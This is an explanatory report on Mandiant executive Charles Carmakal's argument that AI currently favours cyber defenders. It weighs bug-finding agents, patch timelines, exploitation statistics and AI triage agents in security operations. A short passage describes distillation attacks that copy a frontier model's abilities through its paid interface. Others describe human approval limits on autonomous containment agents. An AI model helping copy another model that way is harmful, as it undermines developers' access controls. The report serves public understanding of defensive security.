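# Charles Carmakal on AI for cyber defenders and the balance with attackers

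## What Carmakal says about AI, attackers and defenders

Charles Carmakal is chief technology officer of Mandiant Consulting, the part of Google Cloud that organizations call in when someone has broken into their computers. He argues that artificial intelligence currently helps defenders of computer systems more than attackers, and he describes the contest as a continuous race. His view goes against an old assumption in the field that attackers have the easier job.

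Carmakal's authority on the subject comes from responding to cyberattacks. In his *Prepared Statement* (2024) to a US House subcommittee, he said Mandiant employed more than 900 security experts and had responded to thousands of incidents over 20 years. He led the teams that identified the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders reached their victims through a supplier's software, and handled the Colonial Pipeline disruption of 2021. *Charles Carmakal*, a profile on the website of CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, also lists the attack on the US payments processor Change Healthcare.

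### From flaw to investigation

Suppose a company's employees connect from home through a VPN appliance, a device at the edge of the network that admits people with the right credentials. A mistake in its software lets a specially built request run commands without a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an intruder can use. An intruder discovers it and writes an exploit, the code that makes use of it. No fix exists yet, so the flaw is a zero-day. (Carmakal's testimony defines a zero-day slightly more narrowly, as a flaw the adversary knows of before the vendor does.) The intruder gets in through the appliance and moves on to the file servers.

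Three weeks later the manufacturer learns of the vulnerability and releases a patch, a software update that removes it. The flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The patch protects customers who install it from new break-ins by that route, but those who delay are worse off than before, because other attackers can now compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Analysts call the time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation the time-to-exploit. Here it is minus 21 days, because attackers exploited the flaw three weeks before the patch came out.

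The patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. When someone at the company notices odd network traffic, specialists begin incident response. They work out how the intruder got in, remove the intruder and restore the systems. This can be slow. Carmakal told the subcommittee that his team often finds that intrusions by China-linked groups began months or years earlier. Many of the devices these groups favor are "closed boxes", which means owners cannot install monitoring software on them and may need the vendor's permission even to examine them.

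ITPro's *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers*, an April 2025 interview with Carmakal, mentions a critical flaw in the VPN product Ivanti Connect Secure. Mandiant had reported on the flaw the week before and connected its exploitation to China-linked groups.

The figures in Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), come from the firm's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. These investigations are good evidence about attacks because they record what intruders did on working networks, rather than what they could do in a laboratory test. But they leave out victims who never noticed an attack, and those who hired another firm or none. They are also a poor way to detect attackers' use of AI. If an attacker uses a chatbot to draft a deceptive email or debug an exploit, the victim's logs show the email or exploit but little about how it was written.

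### The attacker's old advantage

Google set out the traditional view in *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), a paper on the "Defender's Dilemma" in security. Attackers can choose among many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. For example, if a company has 100 possible ways in, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being shut, the chance that all of them are shut is only about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 100).

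Google saw three imbalances behind the slogan. Most organizations that hold something worth stealing have no IT staff, let alone security experts. Organizations that do have such staff must prepare for dozens of scenarios and work through large numbers of alerts, while an attacker can concentrate on one victim. Attackers can also keep a zero-day secret and use it for years. Google attributed these imbalances to the internet's founding protocols, which were designed more for reliability than for security, and to software that grows more complex every year. It conceded that, without intervention, AI would make the complexity worse because it helps developers produce more software.

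Google was also right to call the familiar sayings about attackers over-simplified. After getting in, an intruder usually has to take several more steps to reach anything valuable, and each step is a chance to get caught. With ten steps and a one-in-five chance of detection at each, only about 11 percent of intruders get through unseen. AI could help defenders close more of the ways in, or it could raise the odds of noticing an intruder who has got in.

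Google claimed both in its paper, writing that AI offered "the best opportunity to upend the Defender's Dilemma". Its evidence was mostly about recognizing malicious code. Google's VirusTotal service had reported that AI detected malicious scripts up to 70 percent better than traditional methods alone. That figure is the best case, and better script detection falls far short of reversing the overall balance. Google also wrote that success was "by no means assured".

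Mandiant staff had been saying something similar since the previous summer. In Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023), Sandra Joyce, then vice president of Mandiant Intelligence, said the firm had not responded to any incident in which AI had played "even a minor role, as far as we know". Defenders were already using it to analyze suspicious commands and write rules for spotting malware, which Joyce called "really an advantage". The article also includes the warning that defenders would have to use their lead before attackers caught up, but in the outlet's words, not as a quotation.

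### Carmakal in 2025 and 2026

Carmakal discussed AI's effect on attackers and defenders at Google Cloud Next 2025, the company's annual customer conference. ITPro reported his "firm belief" that AI continued to benefit defenders more than attackers, and said that he dismissed fears of AI-made "super malware". Both phrases are the reporter's, and Carmakal's own quoted remarks were more limited. He said that Mandiant responded to "north of a thousand incidents every year", and that in those incidents AI "hasn't meaningfully enabled an adversary to break into an organization". He said attackers mostly used it for routine tasks, such as looking up the commands for a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that runs outward from the victim's machine and lets the intruder back in.

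Carmakal's caseload claim depends on the words "meaningfully" and "break into". Later in the same interview, he described more than a thousand North Koreans who apply for remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and use deepfakes and cloned voices to hide who they are. He acknowledged this as one of the most prominent malicious uses of AI he had seen. The companies that hire these people give them laptops and passwords, so they do not have to break in. AI had therefore already helped some adversaries get inside organizations in 2025, by a route that the caseload claim, read literally, does not cover.

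Mandiant's public wording on attackers' use of AI has also shifted. In 2023 Joyce knew of no incident in which AI played even a minor role. In 2025 Carmakal saw no meaningful role for it. In its 2026 report Mandiant wrote that "adversaries are actively integrating AI into their attacks", while maintaining that these attacks still depend on basic security gaps. All three statements may have been accurate when made, but the 2025 finding cannot be used to describe late 2026.

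Carmakal went further a year after the ITPro interview, when he appeared at Google Cloud Next 2026 on theCUBE, a video program about the technology industry. Morgan Adamski, who leads US cyber, data and technology risk work at the consultancy PwC, appeared with him and said that "the adversaries may have the advantage" but that she was on "team defense". Carmakal said he was on the same team but disagreed with her, saying, "I actually believe that the defenders have the advantage today". He cited the "incredible cyber capabilities" and AI technology now available, and added that it would continuously be a race.

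SiliconANGLE's *Defenders strike back* (2026), the article that accompanied the video on April 24, recast this as a "structural advantage". Carmakal did not use that phrase in the interview, and it doesn't fit well with what he said. The interview is the latest statement found from him on the overall balance, but it predates two reports by his own company's researchers at Google Threat Intelligence Group. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI, and *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from the end of October, covered "machine-speed" intrusions.

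### The argument in four premises

Carmakal has never laid the case out formally. Pieced together from the two interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI can do security work at a scale that people cannot match.
2. Defenders can use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities, and fix them before attackers find them.
3. Defenders have capable models that attackers lack.
4. Attackers will catch up by building models of their own, or by stealing or copying the ones that exist.

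Carmakal told ITPro that AI could take over some human tasks and do them "at a scale that humans can't operate in". That is equally true for an attacker looking for a way into ten thousand companies, so scale alone doesn't favor either side.

Searching their own code is more likely to give defenders a lasting edge. A software maker has the source code, knows what the program is supposed to do, and can check it before release, when no customer is exposed. An outsider often has only the finished product. These advantages don't depend on having a better model than the attacker's, but the fix must still reach customers in time, and Carmakal asked on theCUBE whether organizations could go on patching after 30 days.

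The lead Carmakal claims for defenders depends mostly on access to models, and his remarks about that access are not fully consistent. He said that the good side has "a lot of this capability that the bad folks don't", but he also credited the defenders' advantage to AI technology "that's available to all of us today". Attackers can also buy technology that is on sale to everyone, unless the provider notices them and cuts them off. Nobody can cut off users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The claim that defenders have better access is most plausible for the most capable models, while their developers restrict who may use them. Carmakal did not say which models he had in mind.

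Carmakal said that period will end when adversaries create their own models, steal existing ones, or copy their abilities "through distillation attacks". In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions, without needing to break into it, and trains a second model on the answers until it reproduces some of the first model's abilities. Google reported in February 2026 that this can be done through the ordinary paid interface. It had observed attempts during 2025, but no direct attacks on frontier models from the state-backed groups it tracks.

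If attackers will catch up, the premise about access holds only for a time, and the lead it supports is temporary and of unknown length. That lead can still have a lasting benefit, because flaws that defenders remove now will still be gone when attackers get equally good tools. The size of the benefit depends on how many flaws defenders find before then and how many customers install the patches.

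### Helping defenders more, and being ahead

Carmakal claims both that AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers and, more strongly, that defenders are now ahead overall. If attackers were ahead before AI, as the Defender's Dilemma holds, the first claim could be true and the second false, because AI could narrow the gap without closing it. Nobody can measure each side's strength and what AI adds to it on a single scale, but separating the claims makes it clear which evidence bears on each.

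The 2025 caseload suggests that AI was adding little to break-ins at that time. It doesn't show how much AI was adding to defense or whether defenders were winning. Carmakal's other remarks that day suggest that they weren't, and that attackers were managing well enough without AI. He called the level of Chinese espionage in the United States "unprecedented" and the volume of ransomware attacks "very, very high".

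The 2026 statement sounds like the stronger claim, but his reasons for it concern tools, so he could mean only that defenders have the better AI. People with comparable experience reject the stronger reading. A month before the theCUBE appearance, Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, interviewed Adamski, security executive Alex Stamos and Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia. They told him that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them and that most organizations were not prepared. This is compatible with the weaker claim over the long run but hard to reconcile with a present lead, since a known but unfixed flaw is more useful to an attacker.

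Carmakal's employer also has a financial interest in the conclusion. At the 2025 conference where he spoke to ITPro, Google Cloud announced Google Unified Security, a product suite that uses AI agents (models that plan and carry out a series of actions using software tools). In its current marketing, Google invites customers to bring "machine-speed defense" to their businesses and to take up a Mandiant vulnerability program. PwC, which has an alliance with Google Cloud, sponsored the 2026 interview segment, although SiliconANGLE states that sponsors have no editorial control. Google also has an interest in how AI is regulated. In its 2024 paper, it opposed limits on AI in critical infrastructure, arguing that they would restrict defenders but not attackers.

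Security firms also sell on fear, so a vendor interested only in sales might have told ITPro in 2025 that AI-driven break-ins were everywhere. Carmakal said the opposite, which makes the caseload claim somewhat more credible. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the claim that defenders lead because of the AI they can now buy, which needs support from people who are not selling the tools.

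## Whether defenders can find and fix software flaws first

Software makers are already using AI to search their own code for flaws, which is the most likely source of a lasting advantage for defenders. Carmakal told theCUBE that organizations were using Gemini, Google's AI model, and many other models to look for vulnerabilities in products they had already shipped. He said some of the flaws had existed for 5, 10 or 20 years, and that the models were also helping organizations protect the code they ship in the future.

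A model reads the code and proposes a flaw, a test shows whether the flaw is real, and a person confirms the result. Then the software's maker has to write a patch, and customers have to install it. So far AI has sped up the early steps much more than installation.

### Finding the flaws

Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (August 2026) describes Mandiant's own tool for the early steps. One AI agent maps the code and drafts a list of likely threats, which a person reviews. Other agents look for every place where outside input enters the program and collect the scattered code meant to check it. Another group proposes specific flaws, such as a missing permission check. Several more agents then judge each proposal, and another sorts their verdicts. Finally, Mandiant's consultants try to reproduce each exploit themselves and throw out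 any finding that fails.

Mandiant used the tool while investigating a theft of corporate source code and found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws within two days. In such a case the thief has the same code as the owner, so the owner loses the usual head start and has to find and fix the flaws faster.

Google's best-known flaw-finding agent is Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind developed with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security* (2025). In a case the following summer that was closer to the race Carmakal describes, Google's threat analysts had intelligence that attackers were about to use a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only the attackers knew of. With Big Sleep's help, the analysts identified the flaw and stopped the attack. Google believed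 this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. When Google announced 20 of the agent's finds in 2025, a spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* said Big Sleep had found and reproduced each one without help, but that a human expert reviewed them before Google reported them.

In early 2026 Google built a Gemini-based system to search the code of its Chrome browser. Versions 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and one of the flaws was 13 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. By late July Chrome's total for the year had passed 1,800 fixes, and in August Google (2026) listed another 327 in version 152. These figures are the best evidence for Carmakal's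 claim about old flaws, because they count fixes that went out to users rather than a model's unconfirmed findings.

AI's ability to find flaws in browsers and operating systems may not carry over to other kinds of software. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a Mandiant guide to using AI for this work, explains why those programs suit it so well. Many of their flaws corrupt the computer's memory, so an agent can run its attack and see whether the program crashes. Business software has more flaws of another kind, such as one customer being able to open another customer's invoices. These flaws don't cause a crash, and the code often doesn't show who is supposed to see what. If the agent's test gives no clear result, the agent can't tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the test was badly built. Czarniak also warns that models produce findings much faster than engineers can sort through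 them.

### Fixing them

Google is trying to speed up the next step, patching, with CodeMender, an agent that writes security fixes. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the company said it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. The largest of those projects had 4.5 million lines of code.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to make them crash. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how the two work together. OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the relevant source code. The agent explores several possible causes in parallel, settles on one and writes a patch. The system then tests the patch in an isolated environment to check that the program still compiles, the crash is gone and everything else still works. During the trial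 phase, Google engineers review each patch before a project's volunteers see it.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many open-source maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more time to review than they were worth, which is why there is so much checking. The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs, where a crash gives a clear test. Google now sells CodeMender to companies as well, and developers still review and approve its patches, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

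### Installing the patch

Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was. Suppose a vendor releases a patch and attackers derive a working exploit from it one day later. A customer who installs the patch after 3 days is open to attack for 2 days, and one who installs it after 30 days is open to attack for 29.

If the attackers had needed 25 days to write the exploit, the slower customer would have been open to attack for only 5 days. A 30-day patching routine that was tolerable when exploits took weeks therefore becomes dangerous when they take a day. Early discovery helps only the customers who install the patch in time, so it makes no difference to this customer whether the vendor found the flaw a month or a year before attackers would have.

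Carmakal's question about whether to "still patch after 30 days" is therefore important to his argument. He told theCUBE that organizations already had tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities in their systems and should expect "a surge of new vulnerabilities" because people were using AI to find them. He suggested that organizations might have to patch faster and weigh other risks when deciding what to patch, but he didn't propose a new deadline.

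A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731, shows how little time defenders can have to patch. An AI research agent from an outside company, Hacktron, discovered it. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of public disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. A customer who waited 30 days after disclosure to patch would have been open to attack for at least 26 of them. The discovery was still useful, because otherwise the flaw would have remained for an attacker to find, but much of the benefit went to customers who patched that same week.

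Some users hardly have to act to get security fixes. Google is piloting two Chrome security releases a week and developing updates that install without a browser restart, according to TweakTown's *Google's AI patched more Chrome bugs in two releases*. Patching is much harder in factories, power grids and water systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents on the systems that control such equipment. Only 15 percent of organizations applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half of respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime.

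### The case that attackers gain first

In March 2026, Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski warned about this gap between finding bugs and fixing them. Stamos told Otto that AI developers had a backlog of thousands of bugs they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. Mandia expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". He argued that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that speed makes this imbalance worse.

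Carmakal's argument works best if old software contains a limited number of flaws that defenders can eventually finish fixing. But Stamos also thought each new generation of models might find hundreds more in the same basic programs. If so, defenders would never finish, and the industry would have to rebuild much of its software in safer languages. "And nobody is doing that," he said. Chrome was still getting more than 300 fixes a release in August, which could mean either that Google was working through a large backlog or that the supply of flaws has no visible end.

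Stamos acknowledged that models were good at finding bugs but weren't yet producing large numbers of exploits that could get past the protections in modern processors. He thought that might happen in six months to a year, between September 2026 and March 2027. Stamos and Mandia both work for security companies, and Mandia's builds AI agents that break into networks, so they have a commercial interest in alarming people, as Carmakal does in reassuring them.

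Time-to-exploit is the statistic people most often cite on this side. Mandiant put the mean for 2025 at an "estimated -7 days", meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and -1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Czarniak repeated the 2025 figure in July 2026 as though it were current, but it predates the most capable models of 2026, and Mandiant said it didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

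The mean can also mislead. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days, although the patch came first nine times out of ten. The figure also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. When attackers do exploit a flaw before it is patched, installing patches faster can't stop the first attacks. Only finding the flaw earlier can, so the statistic supports Carmakal's program of searching old code as much as it counts against his optimism.

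Other measurements give different numbers because they count from different events and follow different sets of flaws. IAPS cites a tracker that shows the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation falling from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. The security company VulnCheck measures from the publication of a CVE, and its figure fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. (News reports differ on whether that is a mean or a median.) Both times fell, but none of these numbers reliably shows how long a customer has to install a patch.

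### What happened to the flaws AI found

VulnCheck examined whether attackers were exploiting flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. Its researcher Patrick Garrity used his own records and data from a Berkeley research project to identify 1,061 published vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity concluded that, for now, the newest models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

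That is useful but limited evidence from outside Google. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that none of the major AI bug-hunting programs ran for the whole six months. Flaws published in June also had little time to attract attackers. The study counts only flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI, so the 1,061 don't include any that criminals found with AI and kept secret.

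Project Glasswing is the largest of the bug-hunting programs. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organizations, including Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to release publicly. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Glasswing, but these had produced only 126 published CVEs, and attackers had exploited only one of those.

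Many fixes don't need a CVE, which is a public notice, so a low CVE count doesn't mean that almost nothing got fixed. A software maker that repairs code before release has no customers to warn. Cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, as Markovic noted. CVE records also have no standard label for flaws discovered by AI. Mandiant's tool had a similarly low yield, with 12 CVEs and another dozen on the way from tens of thousands of findings.

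Some findings are also wrong. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program that experts have already searched heavily for flaws, but only one held up, according to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026). Other findings may be real and waiting in the kind of queue Stamos described. The 126 CVEs can't show how many of the 23,000 are wrong and how many are real but still waiting.

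Google's own study came out at the end of September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google observed attackers exploiting only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. (This is much lower than VulnCheck's rate, but VulnCheck's catalogue lists far more exploited flaws, so the two percentages aren't comparable.)

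The total number of exploited vulnerabilities still rose. Google recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to nearly 18. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. If Google included zero-days in those totals, they account for about three of the seven extra cases a month, and flaws that were already public account for the other four. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits. They didn't claim to have shown this, but the 30-day example involves the same method.

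The study also found that AI tended to turn up more serious flaws. Half of the flaws the researchers judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers attributed this largely to research programs aiming the tools at sensitive infrastructure.

The surge Carmakal predicted in April has arrived without a matching surge in exploitation. That is better than Mandia and Stamos feared, at least through August. But it is weak evidence that defenders are ahead, because attackers are exploiting about two-thirds more vulnerabilities a month than in 2025.

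### A safer future after a dangerous transition

Shortly before Carmakal's interview, Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, offered a way to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicted that developers would eventually routinely use AI to find flaws as they wrote software, making code harder to exploit than ever. But he expected "a critical window of risk" first, in which attackers use AI to find flaws in software that nobody has yet hardened. He warned that companies couldn't get through this period by patching at human speed, and advised them to limit how far an intruder could get from any one compromised device.

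Bruce Schneier, a security technologist outside Google, reached a similar view but was less certain of the outcome. His *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) argued that AI flaw-finding is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever". He expected new software to favor defenders if AI learned to write secure code reliably, which it did not yet do.

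Older software worried him more. Many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them, and some can't accept patches at all. Schneier also doubted that AI would learn to fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a fix takes broader testing and a better understanding of the whole program. Defenders would gain the advantage if AI could write and test patches quickly enough for customers to trust them, but otherwise attackers would concentrate on the old systems.

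Carmakal partly agrees with deSouza. He said that "the paradigm is shifting right now" and expected large security gains, and he described much the same pressure as deSouza's window of risk when he spoke about the surge of flaws and 30-day patching. But Carmakal said that defenders have the advantage today, while deSouza saw danger now and expected safety later. Carmakal also predicted that the race would go on, and he didn't predict that code would eventually become hard to exploit.

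## What AI adds to triage, investigation and security operations

Some attackers will get in through unfixed flaws, and others with a stolen password or a convincing phone call. The company's security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and handles alerts, then has to detect them and get them out. Carmakal has said that AI helps with this work too, though his remarks are mostly reported in paraphrase. HumanX, which runs an AI conference, summarized a podcast interview with him, apparently from 2024. According to the summary, which gives no figures, Mandiant used AI daily to detect and respond to attacks faster, and automating repetitive tasks reduced human error and left specialists more time for difficult analysis.

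On theCUBE in 2026, Carmakal talked mainly about finding software flaws. Morgan Adamski argued for using AI in daily monitoring, recalling that analysts used to search huge data files for hours, days or weeks to find a single intrusion.

### What Mandiant has seen at its clients

Jurgen Kutscher, vice president of Mandiant Consulting, wrote in *New Mandiant AI security report* (March 2026) that security teams were using AI to review months of closed tickets, the records of alerts they had already dealt with. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the Mandiant report he was introducing, describes how an analyst might ask which security control failed most often across 500 incidents. The model might then connect a run of locked accounts with some suspicious commands and trace both to one misconfigured system.

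AI also turns plain-language questions into database queries. Analysts used to need a specialized query language to find out how many computers contain a malicious file, but now they can just ask. Kutscher said this let junior staff do more of the searching. Senior analysts have started writing approved prompts into their teams' manuals, partly to reduce the risk that a model invents something or makes a logical mistake.

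During an active incident, AI can build a timeline of the attack from raw records. Different systems record time differently, so investigators used to convert the timestamps by hand before they could see, for example, that a suspicious login came seconds before a malicious command.

These are consultants' observations, and neither document measures the hours saved or the mistakes made. The ticket review matters most to Carmakal's argument because attackers don't normally have a company's incident history, although they can use AI to write queries and scripts as easily as defenders can.

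### One alert from start to finish

Google uses the term "agentic defense" for security operations in which AI agents do part of the investigating and responding. Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that runs a command on the laptop and contacts an unfamiliar web address, and monitoring software raises an alert.

According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent by default waits five minutes for related records to arrive. It then checks whether the alert is clearly harmless and stops if it is. Otherwise it compares the file and the web address with Google's threat intelligence, looks up when the company's systems first encountered them, and reconstructs the chain of programs that led to the command. If something is still unclear, it plans more searches. Finally, it labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation. An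 investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

Mandiant's March report mentions agents in Google Threat Intelligence that can add to this by reverse-engineering files, or taking programs apart to work out what they do. Another agent fetches details such as the employee's last login time and location from outside business systems, according to SecurityBrief US.

An analyst or an automated system then has to decide whether to cut the laptop off from the network. Google combines its agents with playbooks, which run the same preset steps every time. In *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, Google Cloud promises that analysts keep "absolute control" of critical, high-impact actions. The triage agent's documentation mentions only suggested next steps for the analyst. So the agent can conclude on its own that an alert is harmless, but it doesn't isolate the laptop.

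Google's triage agent was generally available by June 2026, while the agents for containment, threat hunting and writing detection rules were still in preview, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) called the threat-hunting agent a positive step but not yet comprehensive.

Google said the triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. But TechInformed pointed out that Google's announcement included no false-positive rates, no range of results across customers and no detailed criteria for when containment needs a person's approval. Without error rates, the speed is hard to evaluate, because an agent could work quickly and still dismiss real threats.

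The agent's stated confidence doesn't establish that a finding is correct either. In *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), a sponsored article in The Hacker News, the training organization SANS argued that a human examiner should check an AI's finding against the original file and have the final say. Google's agent at least displays its searches and reasoning, so an analyst can check them.

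In *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026), Chris Betz, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, sets a design standard that a person should be able to understand any automated defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. This works well when an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, because the owner will complain, but when an agent wrongly dismisses an alert, there may be nobody to notice the error and reverse it.

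### What a triage agent saves and what it misses

An invented example shows the size of both effects. A company gets 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of which come from separate, real intrusions. An agent catches 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

| | Passed to analysts | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real alerts | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 harmless alerts | 199.8 | 9,790.2 |
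| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 |

Analysts now have about 209 alerts to read instead of 10,000, and 9 or 10 of those 209 are real. At Google's figure of 30 minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would take 5,000 hours, or more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts, while 209 would take 13 people.

No ordinary company employs 600 analysts, so the realistic comparison is with 13 people who never review most of their alerts. If they picked 209 at random, they would find a real one about every five days. Teams rank alerts by apparent severity rather than picking at random, but an agent this accurate would still be a large improvement.

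The agent also misses one real intrusion every two days on average, or about 180 a year. Spot checks would rarely reveal these misses. An analyst who reviewed 100 randomly chosen dismissed alerts every day would find a real intrusion about once every 200 days. A better test is to stage harmless attacks and count how many the agent catches.

A single accuracy figure would also hide the problem. This agent is right about 98 percent of the time, but an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Buyers need separate figures for how many real alerts an agent misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

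The example may overstate the risk of missing an intruder, because an intruder who takes several steps may set off several alerts. If the agent had an independent 5 percent chance of missing each alert, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 cases. But the misses are probably not independent, since whatever made the agent dismiss the first alert may also make it dismiss the next two. An attacker who discovers such a blind spot can use it again.

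Results also depend heavily on how many alerts are real. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts rose 685 percent between February and June 2026, with 94.1 percent of them noise and 5.8 percent genuine security risks. Companies' own use of AI is therefore adding to the alerts that vendors sell AI to clear. If 5.8 percent of alerts were real, about three-quarters of what the same agent passed on would be real, but it would miss 29 real ones a day. Those misses would usually matter less than missed intrusions, since a genuine risk isn't necessarily an intrusion.

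### How fast intrusions are

Francis deSouza argues that defenders must automate. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, he told theCUBE (2026) that attacks now take seconds or minutes, which is too fast for people to respond to on their own. He wants AI agents to do most of the defensive work while people set policies and supervise. He also thinks defenders have an advantage because a company knows where its valuable data is and how its employees normally behave. Security teams used to struggle to use all that knowledge, and he thinks AI makes it possible.

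The interviewer, Dave Vellante, supported this by saying that average dwell time had fallen from 48 hours to 25 minutes, figures he attributed to a talk by deSouza the day before. DeSouza replied that he was "absolutely right". Dwell time normally means how long an intruder is inside a network before the victim finds out. Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2026* that the median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and that it was 122 days for espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. The 25-minute figure may measure something other than dwell time, because deSouza had just been talking about how fast intruders spread through a network.

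Vellante also recalled deSouza saying that attackers get new AI models immediately, while most security companies are one or two generations behind. If that is right, Carmakal's claim that defenders have capabilities attackers lack may be true of Google but not of much of the industry.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security noted that only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which is enough to explain the speed without AI. The second group can then use that access "on their own timeline", according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), so defenders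 may have much longer than 22 seconds. Mandiant advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent.

Breakout time is a better guide to how quickly defenders must act. It is the time an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds.

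With its default settings, Google's agent would typically reach a verdict about six minutes after an alert. If staff then needed 30 minutes to approve and carry out containment, the total would be 36 minutes, compared with an hour if the analysis were manual and took 30 minutes. Even 36 minutes is too slow to stop the average intruder, so containment would have to get faster too. This supports deSouza's view that chains of human approval are too slow, but it doesn't show that an AI has to make the containment decision. The agent would also be too slow to catch the 27-second intruder.

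Faster work also doesn't solve the problem of the slowest intrusions. Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor, stayed inside for an average of 393 days. They favored "closed boxes" like those in Carmakal's testimony, where there may be no alert to triage. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so a threat-hunting agent can't search anything older.

### Attackers get clearer feedback

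Sergej Epp, chief information security officer at the cloud security company Sysdig, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders. In an interview for Techzine's *AI gives attackers superpowers, so defenders must use it too*, he argued that AI does best where it is easy to check whether something worked. An attacker's agent runs an exploit and either gets control of the machine or doesn't, so it can learn from each attempt. Defenders receive suspicious signals every minute, and Epp estimated that at least half are false alarms. As the triage example shows, defenders may never find out which of the signals they dismissed were real attacks.

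The best reply is that some defensive work also gives clear results. Google's detection agent, for example, tests its new rules on simulated attacks. In a vendor's own trial, described in *Validating detection rules against live malware with AI* (Botelho, 2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote eight detection rules and then ran live malware in an isolated environment to test them. Four rules did not trigger. Claude investigated and corrected them, and all eight worked on the next run. The trial used about 36 cents of computing, not counting the Claude subscription.

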